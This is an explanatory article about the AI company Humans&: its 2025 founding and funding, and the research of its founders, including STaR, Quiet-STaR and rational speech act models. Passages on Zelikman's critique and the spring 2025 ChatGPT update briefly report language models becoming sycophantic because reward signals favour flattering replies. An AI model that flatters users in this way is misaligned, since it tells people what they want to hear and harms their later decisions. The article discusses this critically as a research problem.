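# Humans&amp;: its founding in 2025 and the backgrounds of its founding team

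## How Humans&amp; was founded, funded and announced, and Georges Harik's part in it

Humans&amp; (the company writes its name in lower case) is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Five people founded it in autumn 2025. It launched publicly on 20 January 2026 with $480 million from investors, about twenty staff and no product. It released its first models the following autumn. Its stated purpose is to build AI that helps groups work together, whereas most chatbots answer one person at a time.

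Scale Venture Partners' *Humans&amp;*, a page by one of the earliest investors, lists the five founders:

- Eric Zelikman, the chief executive, studied at Stanford how language models can learn to reason, then worked on the chatbot Grok at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.
- Andi Peng was a research scientist at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.
- Georges Harik was Google's seventh employee and worked on its first advertising systems.
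- Noah Goodman is a professor of psychology and computer science at Stanford.
- Yuchen He also came from xAI and also worked on Grok.

Accounts of these people's work repeatedly use three technical terms. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In post-training, the later stage, developers train the model further to behave as they want. One post-training method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries things, receives a score called the reward, and is adjusted to score higher.

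### Formation and funding

The sources differ slightly on when the company began. The news aggregator Particle's *Humans&amp; Lands $480 Million Seed at $4.48 Billion Valuation* gives September 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Newly launched AI startup Humans&amp; raises $480M round backed by Nvidia, GV* (2026), published on launch day, describes the company as "three-month-old", which points to late October. Scale Venture Partners dates its first investment to October, and Scale's Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Announcing our investment in humans&amp;*, adds that the firm backed the founders before they had found an office. The dates are consistent if the founders began in September and took their first outside money in October, but without a registration document, the evidence supports nothing more exact than autumn 2025. Ramakrishnan's post names only Zelikman and Harik as founders, perhaps because those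 two first approached the firm.

The first funding figures appeared in the press on 31 October. PANews' *AI company Humans is in talks to raise $1 billion* (2025), relaying a report in Forbes, said Zelikman was seeking $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the price that the share sale would imply for the whole company. PANews also wrote that the planned training method would probably need more computing power than the usual ones, which would explain why a company with no product wanted so much money.

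On 20 January 2026 the company announced that it had raised about half of that, $480 million, in a seed round (a first substantial sale of shares to investors) at a valuation of $4.48 billion. Reuters' *AI startup Humans&amp; raises $480 million at $4.5 billion valuation* (2026) attributes both numbers to the company. No one has said publicly whether the founders lowered their target or Forbes had reported a figure meant as a starting point for negotiation.

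SV Angel, a venture capital firm, led the round with Harik. *Humans&amp; Raises $480 Million Seed Funding At $4.48 Billion Valuation* (Chowdhry, 2026), which draws on the company's announcement, lists the other main investors as the chip maker Nvidia, Jeff Bezos, Alphabet's venture fund GV, Emerson Collective, Forerunner, S32, DCVC, Human Capital, Felicis and CRV. The funding database StartupIntros (2026) adds several individuals, including Igor Babuschkin and Yuhuai Wu, two xAI co-founders who were Zelikman's bosses before he left to start Humans&amp;.

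In March 2026 the company's lawyers gave a different total, putting the round at "over $500 million" and the valuation at approximately $4.5 billion (Goodwin, 2026). Both totals could be right. The January valuation of $4.48 billion is exactly $4 billion more than the $480 million raised, so the parties probably agreed that the company was worth $4 billion before the new money came in. On that reading the January investors bought about 10.7 per cent of it. If a few more investors paid the same price per share after the launch, the round would pass $500 million and the valuation would pass $4.5 billion. Goodwin doesn't explain the difference, so this is a guess, though late additions to a round are common. The $4.8 billion in the headline of Bowden (2026), *New AI Startup Humans&amp; Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation*, is a misprint; the article itself gives $4.48 billion.

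Sources disagree about where the founders had worked and whether Goodman was one of them. PANews wrote in October that Zelikman's co-founders included researchers from Meta, but none of the five founders came to the company from Meta. The most likely explanation is a loose use of "founder", since Chowdhry's list of backgrounds for the "founding team" includes Meta, and SiliconANGLE names Meta among the former employers of the first twenty or so staff. The business site Founded describes Goodman as an adviser, while Scale Venture Partners, Particle and PANews all count him as a co-founder. Scale's list deserves more weight than a news summary because Scale invested in the company.

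### The launch statement and its four aims

The company introduced itself on LinkedIn with a manifesto that didn't mention its $480M seed round. SiliconSnark joked about the omission in *Humans&, Human-Centric AI, and the Art of Not Mentioning a $480M Seed* (2026). Chowdhry's article, Ramakrishnan's post and the website of the investor DCVC all describe AI as "connective tissue" that joins people within an organisation. These accounts follow the company's own wording so closely that they are good evidence only of what the founders wanted to say.

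DCVC's version also lists the four parts of the technical programme: long-horizon RL, multi-agent RL, memory, and user understanding.

Suppose four colleagues must decide whether to release a product in May or June. Ana runs the testing and wants June. Ben, in sales, wants May because of a trade fair. Chloe will accept either. Dev is on leave, but in March he wrote in the group's chat that a supplier would be closed for the first half of June. Ben asks an ordinary chatbot for the case for May, Ana asks for the case for June, and each gets a persuasive memo. Both are pleased, but the group is no closer to choosing a date, and nobody has remembered the supplier.

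Long-horizon training rewards what happens over many turns or days instead of the quality of a single reply. RL usually trains a model to increase a discounted sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In an invented example, the model can either write Ben's memo, which he would rate at 0.9, or ask him what he needs from the trade fair, which he would rate at 0.6. A date the whole group keeps to is worth 10 points and comes twenty messages later, with a probability of 30 per cent after the memo and 70 per cent after the question. If γ is 0.5, the later reward shrinks about a million times, and the memo has the higher total, 0.9 to 0.6. If γ is 0.99, the later reward keeps 82 per cent of its value, and the question has the higher total, about 6.3 to 3.4. The company wants this reversal. The venture capital firm Felicis, another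 investor, also complains that present reward systems train models to pursue the most immediate "right" outcome.

Feedback in this kind of training is slow and sparse. A group's decision yields one score after several weeks, and the training process must then determine which of many messages led to it. One remedy is a user simulator, a model trained to act as a person would in conversation. It can stand in for Ben and Ana thousands of times. Ramakrishnan links the company's plans to Zelikman's earlier work on such simulators.

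The press mostly used "long-horizon" in a second sense. SiliconANGLE explained it as the ability to carry out complex tasks that take a model hours or more. The founders' emphasis is close to the opposite, since Peng has said that one reason she left Anthropic was its interest in models that work alone for many hours. A model can be good at both solitary work and collaboration, but the training differs. The reward for a long solitary task depends on the finished work, while the reward for a long collaboration depends partly on what other people go on to do.

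Multi-agent RL trains a model in a setting where several parties act and each party's result depends on what the others do. In the example, the memo for Ben changes what Ben writes to Ana, which changes what Ana asks for next. A model trained with only one user gets no practice with this effect. SiliconANGLE understood the aim as getting AI models to cooperate on tasks with several steps. The founders probably mean people as well, given how much they talk about groups.

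Memory would let the model retrieve Dev's message from March, but it also creates a problem that hardly arises when a chatbot has only one user. If Ben has told the model privately that he could accept June, should the model use that when it talks to Ana? The January announcements don't resolve this question.

User understanding means working out what each person wants, knows and would accept. Ben demands May because he needs something to show at the fair. A model that inferred this, or asked him, could propose a demonstration in May and the release in late June, after Ana's tests and once the supplier has reopened. According to SiliconANGLE, the company wanted its models to ask people for the information a task requires. Ramakrishnan's list of intended skills is similar: helping users clarify what they mean, proposing plans, negotiating trade-offs and keeping track of context over time.

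### Reception in January 2026

The amount of money drew more comment than the programme. In *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood That Her Safety Is His*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Landymore mocked former employees of Anthropic and xAI, backed by Nvidia and Bezos, for presenting themselves as protectors of human workers. He observed that AI companies seldom admit to replacing people and prefer phrases such as "boosting productivity", and he left open whether the founders of Humans&amp; were sincere or had seen a business opportunity.

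Criticising the company's motives does not establish whether its training would work. A harder objection to answer is that software that helps a team of ten coordinate better may also let an employer manage with seven, whatever its makers intended. The company did not rule out automation either. SiliconANGLE, citing the New York Times, reported that its models would take over "other tasks that suit machines". Ben Shneiderman, a University of Maryland computer scientist whom Landymore quotes from the same newspaper, judged human-centred design by whether people keep control, but a company could meet that standard and still reduce the number of jobs.

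It was also hard to tell what Humans&amp; would sell. Landymore repeats the New York Times's comparison to an "AI version of an instant messaging app". Chowdhry describes both a tool for smoother collaboration and an "orchestrator" that coordinates workflows, while the investors call it a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable models. These businesses would have different competitors. In remarks to the New York Times that Landymore reprints, Zelikman spoke more about the company's direction than its product. He said AI could "allow people to do more together" and that the current question-and-answer pattern would not lead there.

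OpenAI, a competitor, had already begun a trial of group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025. The trial ran in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan and allowed up to twenty people in a conversation. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) reported that most users so far preferred to talk to AI one on one. This could mean that demand was weak, which would count against Humans&amp;, or that people disliked the behaviour of a model trained for single users more than the idea of group chats. The trial could not show which explanation was right, but the founders were in effect betting on the second.

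### Georges Harik

Harik, the most experienced of the founders, began his career in a branch of AI far from language models. He wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan on genetic algorithms, programs that search for a solution by imitating evolution. Such a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, each written as a string of digits, discards the worse ones, and makes new candidates by cutting two strings and joining the pieces. A cut can separate digits that are useful only in combination. Any cut separates two digits at opposite ends of a string of twenty, but only one of the nineteen possible cuts separates two neighbours. In *Learning gene linkage to efficiently solve problems of bounded difficulty*, Harik (1997) worked on ways for the algorithm to identify which digits belong together and pass them on as a unit.

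*Georges Harik*, in the directory The Org, lists Harik at the Illinois Genetic Algorithms Laboratory from 1993 to 1997, then at the computer maker Silicon Graphics, and at Google from January 1999. The dates may be unreliable, because they place him at both companies for all of 1999. At Google he contributed to AdWords and AdSense, the two advertising products that came to fund the company. AdWords shows advertisements beside search results. Ramakrishnan credits Harik with writing its business plan, while the profile site me.sh calls him only a co-author of the product plan. AdSense, which Google launched on 18 June 2003, places advertisements on other people's websites. In the launch press release, quoted by PPC Land (2026), Google promised advertisements "precisely targeted to the specific content of their individual web pages".

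AdWords could match advertisements to what a person searched for, but AdSense had to infer a reader's interests from the web page they were reading. *Methods and apparatus for serving relevant advertisements* (Dean, Harik and Bucheit, 2010), a patent that Google applied for in 2002, describes a way to do this. The system extracts a list of topics from the page, compares it with the keywords an advertiser has chosen, and treats the advertisement as relevant if the two are similar enough. A separate component then ranks the relevant advertisements, for example by how much each is worth to the advertiser.

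Most of the ingenuity lies in extracting the topics. The inventors use a page called "Travels in Italy", on which "the" appears 100 times, "restaurant" 20 times and "chianti" 10 times. A plain count would make "the" the main topic. They therefore give more weight to words that are rare across a large collection of documents and less to words that are common. They state no formula, but a standard one multiplies the count by the logarithm of the word's rarity. If every document contains "the", one in 50 contains "restaurant" and one in 10,000 contains "chianti", the scores are:

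- "the": 100 × log₁₀(1) = 0
- "restaurant": 20 × log₁₀(50) ≈ 34
- "chianti": 10 × log₁₀(10,000) = 40

The system takes the highest-scoring candidates, or all those above a threshold, as the page's topics, and a wine merchant who chose the keyword "chianti" gets a match. Dean and colleagues also list other clues to the topic, such as the words other sites use when they link to the page and the recent searches of its visitors. If someone searched for "italian wine" just before opening the page, it may be about Italian wine.

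Matching words in this way fails when the page and the advertiser use different words for the same thing. Harik worked on that problem with Noam Shazeer, who later co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They built PHIL, the Probabilistic Hierarchical Inferential Learner, which *Google’s Second Most Important Algorithm?* (2018), a post from the blog SEO by the Sea, reconstructs from patents and Steven Levy's book on Google. PHIL grouped words that tend to occur together into clusters that stood for concepts, so it could compare the concepts in a page with those in an advertisement even if the two shared few words. For an ambiguous query, it could offer results for each meaning in proportion to its likelihood. According to Levy, AdSense ran on PHIL and took only its name from Applied Semantics, a company Google had bought, although many people assumed the technology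 came from there too.

AdSense and the models Humans&amp; proposes both have to infer what people want from what they write. AdSense relies on indirect evidence, without asking the reader, and succeeds if the reader clicks within seconds. Harik's new company wants to build models that ask people what they want, and to judge them by whether things go well weeks later.

Harik went on to direct Googlettes, Google's name for its small in-house ventures, according to the World Economic Forum biography *Georges Harik*. Gmail, Google Talk and the social network Orkut are among the products that me.sh links to him. He later founded the messaging service imo.im, which gives him more experience with communication software than his Humans& co-founders. He also co-founded hslabs, an open-source AI research lab, and began investing in young companies, typically up to $25,000 at a time.

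Harik's part in the $480 million round was unusual because he was both a founder and a lead investor. A lead investor normally negotiates the price that the others then pay. Founders gain from a high price because they give up less of the company for the same money, while investors gain from a low one, so Harik had an interest in both. This makes the $4.48 billion valuation a little less informative than one set entirely by outsiders. However, SV Angel co-led the round, Nvidia, GV and Bezos also invested, and none of them had a founder's reason to overpay. The January announcements do not break the round down by investor, so the size of Harik's stake is unknown.

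Harik contributed research as well as money and contacts. Ramakrishnan points to his recent work on probabilistic programming, Goodman's field, and on Quiet-STaR, a method for training a language model to reason silently as it reads ordinary text. Harik wrote the Quiet-STaR paper with Zelikman and Goodman in 2024, more than a year before the three of them started Humans&. The investor at Felicis, whom Harik had managed at Silicon Graphics, recalls that paper as the moment the group seemed to be "chasing something genuinely new".

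## Eric Zelikman: teaching models from their own reasoning

Eric Zelikman studied symbolic systems at Stanford, a degree that combines computer science with philosophy and psychology, and returned in September 2021 for a doctorate under Nick Haber and Noah Goodman. Six months later he published his best-known paper, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Language models answered hard questions better if they first wrote a rationale, the steps of reasoning that lead to an answer, but few datasets contained rationales, and paying people to write them was expensive. *STaR* had the model write its own rationales for training. Goodman was a co-author, and Yuhuai Wu, who shared first authorship, was later one of Zelikman's bosses at xAI.

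### How STaR works

STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples that include rationales. One round has four steps:

1. Put the worked examples in front of each question, so that the model imitates them and writes a rationale followed by an answer.
2. Keep the rationale only if the answer is right.
3. For each question the model got wrong, give it the right answer as a hint and have it write a new rationale. If this one ends in the right answer, keep it and delete the hint, as if the model had worked unaided.
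4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept, which means training it further on those examples.

The fine-tuned model then writes the rationales for the next round, and this repeats until accuracy stops rising. Without the hints, the model would learn nothing from the questions it fails, and progress would stop once it couldn't solve any new ones.

Suppose the training set has ten questions and the model gets four right on its first attempt. One question it misses is how many 6-pen packs Mia must buy if she needs 20 pens. The model writes that 20 ÷ 6 is about 3.3 and answers 3. Given the hint that the answer is 4, it writes that three packs hold only 18 pens and four hold 24. With hints, it also solves two more of the questions it missed, leaving three unsolved. The original model then trains on the seven solved examples. Afterwards it might solve six of the ten without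 hints, so the next round has more and harder examples to train on.

However, one of the first four successes may rest on faulty reasoning. Suppose the model is asked how many 2-metre pieces fit in a 4-metre rope, writes "4 − 2 = 2" and answers 2. The answer is right, so the rationale goes into the training set, and the model learns to subtract when it should divide. For a 6-metre rope, it would then answer 4 instead of 3.

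### The link to reinforcement learning

STaR looks like a way of collecting data, but Zelikman and colleagues showed that it approximates RL. Let the reward be 1 if the model's answer ŷ matches the known answer y, and 0 otherwise, written 1(ŷ = y). The expected total reward over all questions xᵢ is

J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)]

where E is an average over the rationales r̂ᵢ and answers ŷᵢ that the model might produce. Training needs the gradient of J, which gives the change in the model's parameters that raises J fastest. For any probability p, ∇p = p · ∇log p, and so

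∇J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇log p(ŷᵢ, r̂ᵢ | xᵢ)]

The second factor is the direction that makes the model more likely to write the same rationale and answer again. Fine-tuning on that example moves the model in the same direction. The first factor multiplies the second by 1 or 0. In the ten-question example, four terms remain and six become zero, which has the same effect as discarding the six failures.

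The match isn't exact, because STaR uses the model's most probable text instead of a random sample and takes many training steps on the same batch of examples. The hinted rationales fit the formula less well, because the model has already seen the answer when it writes them. Zelikman and colleagues left closer study of the connection to later work.

### What STaR achieved

The experiments used GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, each with five options. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps to solve.

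| Method | CommonsenseQA, % right | GSM8K, % right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0 | not reported |

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J trained with STaR almost matched GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. The third test was adding numbers of up to five digits. GPT-J at first got less than 1 per cent of two-digit sums right, and one round with hints raised that to 32 per cent. After 16 rounds, its accuracy on the whole test reached 89.5 per cent, compared with 76.3 per cent for a model trained on sums without written steps.

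The CommonsenseQA result slightly overstates the method's performance, because it comes from the best round. It also depended on leaving the worked examples in the fine-tuning text. With neither those examples nor the hints, the score was 60.9 per cent, hardly better than training on answers alone. On GSM8K the method scored nearly twice as high as ordinary fine-tuning, but the model still failed nine problems in ten.

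Multiple-choice questions also make the rope problem worse, because a model can be right by luck. Suppose it reasons soundly on 30 per cent of questions and guesses on the rest. With five options, it guesses right on another 14 per cent, so almost a third of the rationales that pass the filter come from guesses; with two options, more than half do. In one of the real examples Zelikman and colleagues published, the question asked where a small dog would be barking after a squirrel ran up to its home. The model reasoned that squirrels are not small dogs and chose the right answer, "tree". When the researchers sampled more varied rationales to find more right answers, the trained models got worse, because more of those answers rested on bad reasoning.

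The rationales did improve on the whole. On questions that both models had answered correctly, crowdworkers were 30 per cent more likely to rank STaR's rationales above those GPT-J wrote before the training. They also preferred STaR's rationales to human ones, but this is weak evidence of quality, as the human set included an unreadable entry about Pokémon cards. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, reports that such training often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. This is plausible because STaR trains only on successes, so the model sees no examples of justified doubt.

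### Quiet-STaR

STaR needs questions with known answers, which most text doesn't provide. But ordinary text leaves much of its reasoning unstated, such as the steps a proof skips or the motives behind a remark. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a model that reasoning from web pages, using the rest of the page in place of known answers.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Under Quiet-STaR, it generates a short hidden thought, for instance 16 tokens long, after every token before it predicts what comes next. A special start marker and end marker enclose each thought. The numbers that represent these markers start as those for a dash, which writers often use for a pause, and training then adjusts them. To save time during training, the program generates the thoughts for all positions in a passage in parallel and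 prevents each thought from using the others.

At first the thoughts are of little use and would spoil the predictions. A small additional network therefore sets a mixing weight w for each token:

final prediction = w × (prediction after the thought) + (1 − w) × (prediction without it)

The model can thus start by mostly ignoring its thoughts and rely on them more as they improve. To improve them, the method writes several thoughts at the same position and compares how well each predicts the next few tokens of the real text. The reward for one thought is

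r = log p(following text, given this thought) − log(average of p over all the thoughts)

One of the paper's examples uses a web page about magnesium nitride, where the next words explain that the compound forms when magnesium is heated. The model generated a useful thought, that the reaction starts from magnesium. If the model gives the actual continuation a probability of 0.4 after that thought and 0.1 after an irrelevant one, the average is 0.25 and the rewards are about 0.47 and −0.92. Zelikman and colleagues found training more stable when they dropped the negative rewards, so Quiet-STaR, like STaR, learned only from successful reasoning.

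They applied the method to Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it zero-shot, meaning with no worked examples and no training on the test tasks. After training on technical web pages, the model's score rose from 5.9 to 10.9 per cent on GSM8K and from 36.3 to 47.2 per cent on CommonsenseQA. Training on more general web text raised the scores less, to 8.1 and 42.6 per cent. Longer thoughts helped more. The method mainly helped the model predict difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem, and made little difference on the average token.

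The method required a lot of computation. With 16-token thoughts, a 100-token reply required 1,600 hidden tokens, many of them for words that needed no thought, because the method could not limit thoughts to the places where they were useful. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) tried to eliminate this extra computation by training the model in stages until it could predict well without generating thoughts.

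Another result in the Quiet-STaR paper helps explain why the field took a different route. Reasoning aloud brought a much larger gain than thinking silently after each word. The original Mistral model solved 40.6 per cent of a sample of 128 GSM8K problems when the researchers asked it to reason aloud step by step and took the most common answer from eight attempts. Adding hidden thoughts raised this to 47.7 per cent, a difference of only nine problems.

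### How the idea became standard

By 2025, developers of reasoning models were using extra computing power to have a model write one long rationale before its answer. They trained the model with RL on questions whose answers a program can check. OpenAI's o1 brought such models to the public in September 2024, and in January 2025 DeepSeek described how it trained its R1 model. The reward for a right answer is essentially the one in STaR, but the newer methods usually keep updating the same model and make failed attempts less likely instead of discarding them. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) treats STaR as an early form of this approach. STaR was itself inspired by Expert Iteration, a 2017 method in which a fast program learns to imitate a slower, stronger one. STaR and Quiet-STaR are now mainly of historical interest, but developers still widely train models on their own successful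 attempts.

### At xAI

Zelikman took leave from Stanford in March 2024 to join xAI, where he worked until he left to found Humans&. On his website, he calls himself "a key contributor to the pretraining data for Grok 2". He also writes that he started and scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning in Grok 3, and that he built the infrastructure and recipe for Grok 4's agent training, which teaches a model to carry out tasks with tools.

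xAI's announcements confirm that it did this kind of work, but they name no individuals. Its *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) attributes the model's reasoning to RL on a scale the company called unprecedented. Grok 3 scored 93.3 per cent on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school pupils, when it pooled 64 attempts at each problem. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the RL used mainly mathematics and coding problems. For the next model, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL on a cluster of 200,000 chips, using training questions with checkable answers from many more fields. In *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, Palazzolo saw the tenfold increase in computing power for RL between the two models as a sign that AI companies were shifting effort from pretraining to post-training.

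Other people can also claim credit for these achievements. Keiran Paster, who had earlier helped compile the technical web pages used for Quiet-STaR, writes that he was an initial member of xAI's reasoning team, designed the training and data recipes for Grok 3's reasoning models, and led the work on RL data for Grok 4. Wu, Zelikman's co-author on STaR, led the reasoning team until he left in February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Zelikman's and Paster's accounts are compatible, because starting a project and designing its data are different jobs, but both men mention a "recipe". *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, also from DeepLearning.AI, notes that xAI had not described how it built the model, so outsiders can't tell how much credit each person deserves. It is reasonable to believe that Zelikman helped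 apply, at a much larger scale, an idea he had tested on a 6-billion-parameter model.

### His criticism of single-reply training

In October 2025, a few weeks after leaving xAI, Zelikman explained on the podcast *No Priors* why he no longer thought this line of work was enough. He had gone into AI to free people to pursue what they care about, and at first assumed automation was the way to do it. He came to think the harder part was understanding people's goals.

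Zelikman has criticized developers for training models on separate tasks and treating a conversation as a series of single turns. This training does little to encourage a model to find out what a person is trying to achieve, or to consider how its advice will affect them later. He linked this approach to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and to models' failure to earn trust. He also objected to the industry's habit of removing people from the process for the sake of efficiency, since people catch errors and, in his view, make more capable systems possible.

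After an update made ChatGPT notably sycophantic in spring 2025, OpenAI published an explanation that supports part of this. According to the explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the model receives a prompt and writes responses during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI rates each response using several reward signals. A flattering reply can score well under such a system even if it leads to a bad decision a month later.

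STaR does not reward a model for asking a clarifying question. One CommonsenseQA question says that Billy bought coffee while waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and asks where he might have been. The options include an airport and a train station. Zelikman and colleagues considered the question ambiguous, but the dataset accepts only the train station. A person might ask how she was travelling. STaR would give that reply a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer, and filter it out of the training set. The model is therefore trained on thousands of answers and no clarifying questions. Many decisions, such as which month to release a product, also have no answer key, so the reward cannot be calculated.

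Quiet-STaR doesn't need an answer key because it rewards thoughts that help the model predict the text that follows. In a meeting transcript, that text includes what other people say, so a correct inference about what Ben wants will earn a reward. The reward is the same whether the model correctly predicts Ben's anger or his agreement, so this training could help to build a user simulator but would not teach a model to treat Ben well.

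These limits come from the choice of reward, and RL allows other choices. Long-horizon training would keep the formula for J but score a whole conversation by its outcome, instead of scoring a single answer as 1 or 0. Goodman and colleagues adapted STaR in this direction with STaR-GATE.

An obvious objection to Zelikman's view is that general models may pick up these skills anyway, through scale and ordinary post-training. STaR's history lends this some support, because the method failed on arithmetic with the older and smaller GPT-2, which could not reason well enough to get started, but worked with GPT-J. Ratings of single replies can also reward a good question if the raters value one. xAI wrote that Grok 3, when given internet access, learned to "query for missing context", so RL on checkable tasks can teach a model to look for information it lacks, at least from a search engine. Some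 sycophancy may also be easy to reduce. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models flattered users less if they first rephrased a statement as a question, such as changing "May is clearly the best month" to "Is May the best month?" This worked much better than telling the model not to be sycophantic and required no new training.

The reply is convincing about asking questions, which a large model could learn to do from well-chosen ratings of single replies. It is weaker on long-term effects. A larger model may have learned from its training text that flattery does harm over time, but if the reward depends on an immediate rating, training will still favour flattery whenever raters like it. Long-horizon training could correct this, but Zelikman admitted on the podcast that evidence of later effects is hard to collect, and compared the task to studying a slowly progressing disease.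 Larger companies could also collect this evidence, and they have far more users to learn from. xAI said in July 2025 that it planned to move beyond checkable rewards to "complex real-world problems".

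## Noah Goodman: modelling how people think and communicate

Noah Goodman came to AI from mathematics and psychology. According to *Curriculum Vitae of Noah D. Goodman*, he finished a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Texas at Austin in 2003, moved to MIT in 2005 and joined Stanford's psychology department in 2010. He later worked at Uber's AI laboratory. In April 2025, SCAI's conference biography *Noah Goodman* (2025) listed him as both an associate professor at Stanford and a research engineer at Google DeepMind.

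He appears to have kept his Stanford post after Humans& launched. The psychology department's page, Stanford University's *Noah Goodman*, still listed him as professor of psychology and of computer science in May 2026, and another Stanford page did so in June. The pages don't show how he divides his time, and he could be on leave and still be listed. A part-time role at the company could explain why the business site Founded calls him an adviser.

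### Probabilistic programs

Much of Goodman's research treats thinking as inference from incomplete evidence. People see wet grass and conclude that it rained, or hear a remark and work out what the speaker wants. A probabilistic program can express such reasoning. It makes random choices, so each run can give a different result, and the possible runs together define a probability distribution.

In 2008 Goodman and four colleagues at MIT presented Church, a programming language for this purpose named after the logician Alonzo Church. Researchers at the time usually described a probabilistic model in a mixture of English and mathematics, then wrote new code to draw conclusions from it. Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2012) explain in *Church* that researchers using the language had to write only the model. The command `eval` runs the program, and `query` runs it on the condition that some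 statement is true.

One of the paper's examples asks why the grass is wet. With invented probabilities, and in plain words instead of Church's own notation, the program might be:

```
rain      = true with probability 0.3
sprinkler = true with probability 0.2
wet       = rain or sprinkler
condition:  wet is true
question:   did it rain?
```

Out of 100 typical days, 24 have rain alone, 14 have the sprinkler alone, 6 have both and 56 have neither. The grass is wet on 44 days, and it rained on 30 of those, so learning that the grass is wet raises the probability of rain from 30 to 68 per cent. If we also learn that the sprinkler was on, only 20 days remain, 6 of them rainy, and the probability falls back to 30 per cent because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass. People reason this way too, and the model produces this pattern without a separate rule.

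The simplest way to answer a query is to run the program many times, discard the runs in which the grass stayed dry, and count the rest. STaR filters rationales similarly. Discarding runs is slow when the observation is rare, so Goodman and colleagues also described faster approximate methods.

Two other features make Church suitable for modelling people. It can store the result of a random choice, so a person who is patient in one part of a program stays patient in later parts. It also allows one query inside another, so a program can represent someone inferring what someone else thinks.

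Church was based on Lisp, a language that few programmers use. In 2014, Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller introduced WebPPL, which brought the same approach to a subset of JavaScript so models could run in a web browser. Goodman also helped develop Pyro at Uber, which released it in 2017. Pyro works in Python and lets programmers use neural networks as parts of a probabilistic program. It also added approximate inference that can handle large datasets.

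### The rational speech act model

If a teacher says that some of the students passed, listeners usually conclude that some failed, although the sentence would also be true if everyone had passed. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such conclusions in 1975 by assuming that speakers cooperate by trying to be truthful, informative and brief. In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) turned this idea into a calculation, now known as the rational speech act model.

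The model has a literal listener L₀, a speaker S₁ who chooses words to inform that listener, and a second listener L₁ who reasons about the speaker. In the general form that Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out, the formulas are:

L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × T(u, s)

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

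Here u is what the speaker says and s is what the speaker might mean. P(s) is how likely that meaning was beforehand, and T(u, s) is 1 if the words are true of it and 0 if not. C(u) is the effort of saying the words, measured for instance by their length, and α sets how strongly the speaker prefers the most useful words. ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step in each formula is to scale the results to add up to 1.

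Suppose there are three objects, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may use one word. All words take equal effort to say, all objects are equally likely and α is 1.

| | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief on hearing "blue" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chance that the speaker says "blue" for this object | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Reasoning listener's belief on hearing "blue" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

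A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time and "square" half the time, because each word fits two objects. A speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" twice as often as "blue", because "circle" identifies the object for certain and "blue" has only an even chance. When the reasoning listener hears "blue", the square is more likely, because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". The chance of hearing "blue" is 0.5 for the square and 0.33 for the circle, so the listener gives the square a probability of 0.6 and the circle 0.4.

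The conclusion depends on the assumptions. If α is 3, the speaker chooses words more carefully and the probability of the square rises to 0.82. If the listener already thought the circle was twice as likely as the square, the circle becomes more likely, with a probability of 0.57 against 0.43 for the square.

### The experiment and its critics

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people recruited online. Each saw one set of three objects that differed in two features, such as colour and shape, and divided an imaginary $100 between the options. According to the paper's supplement, *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), 206 speakers bet on which word they would use for a marked object, and 263 listeners bet on which object a given word referred to. The other 276 people bet on the object after learning only that the speaker had used a word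 they didn't know. Their bets showed how much each object stood out, and Frank and Goodman used them as P(s).

The model's predictions correlated with the speakers' bets at 0.98 and with the listeners' at 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of those predictions were easy, because a word such as "green" may fit only one object. When predictions of 0 and 100 were excluded, the correlation with the listeners' bets was 0.87.

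Marcus and Davis (2013) objected that the good fit depended on an arbitrary choice of decision rule. The model's speakers say "circle" for the blue circle two-thirds of the time, but the standard rule in decision theory is to always take the best option. Under that rule, "blue" could only mean the blue square, and the listener would bet everything on it, which the participants did not do. Marcus and Davis also thought that telling speakers to divide their money discouraged all-or-nothing answers.

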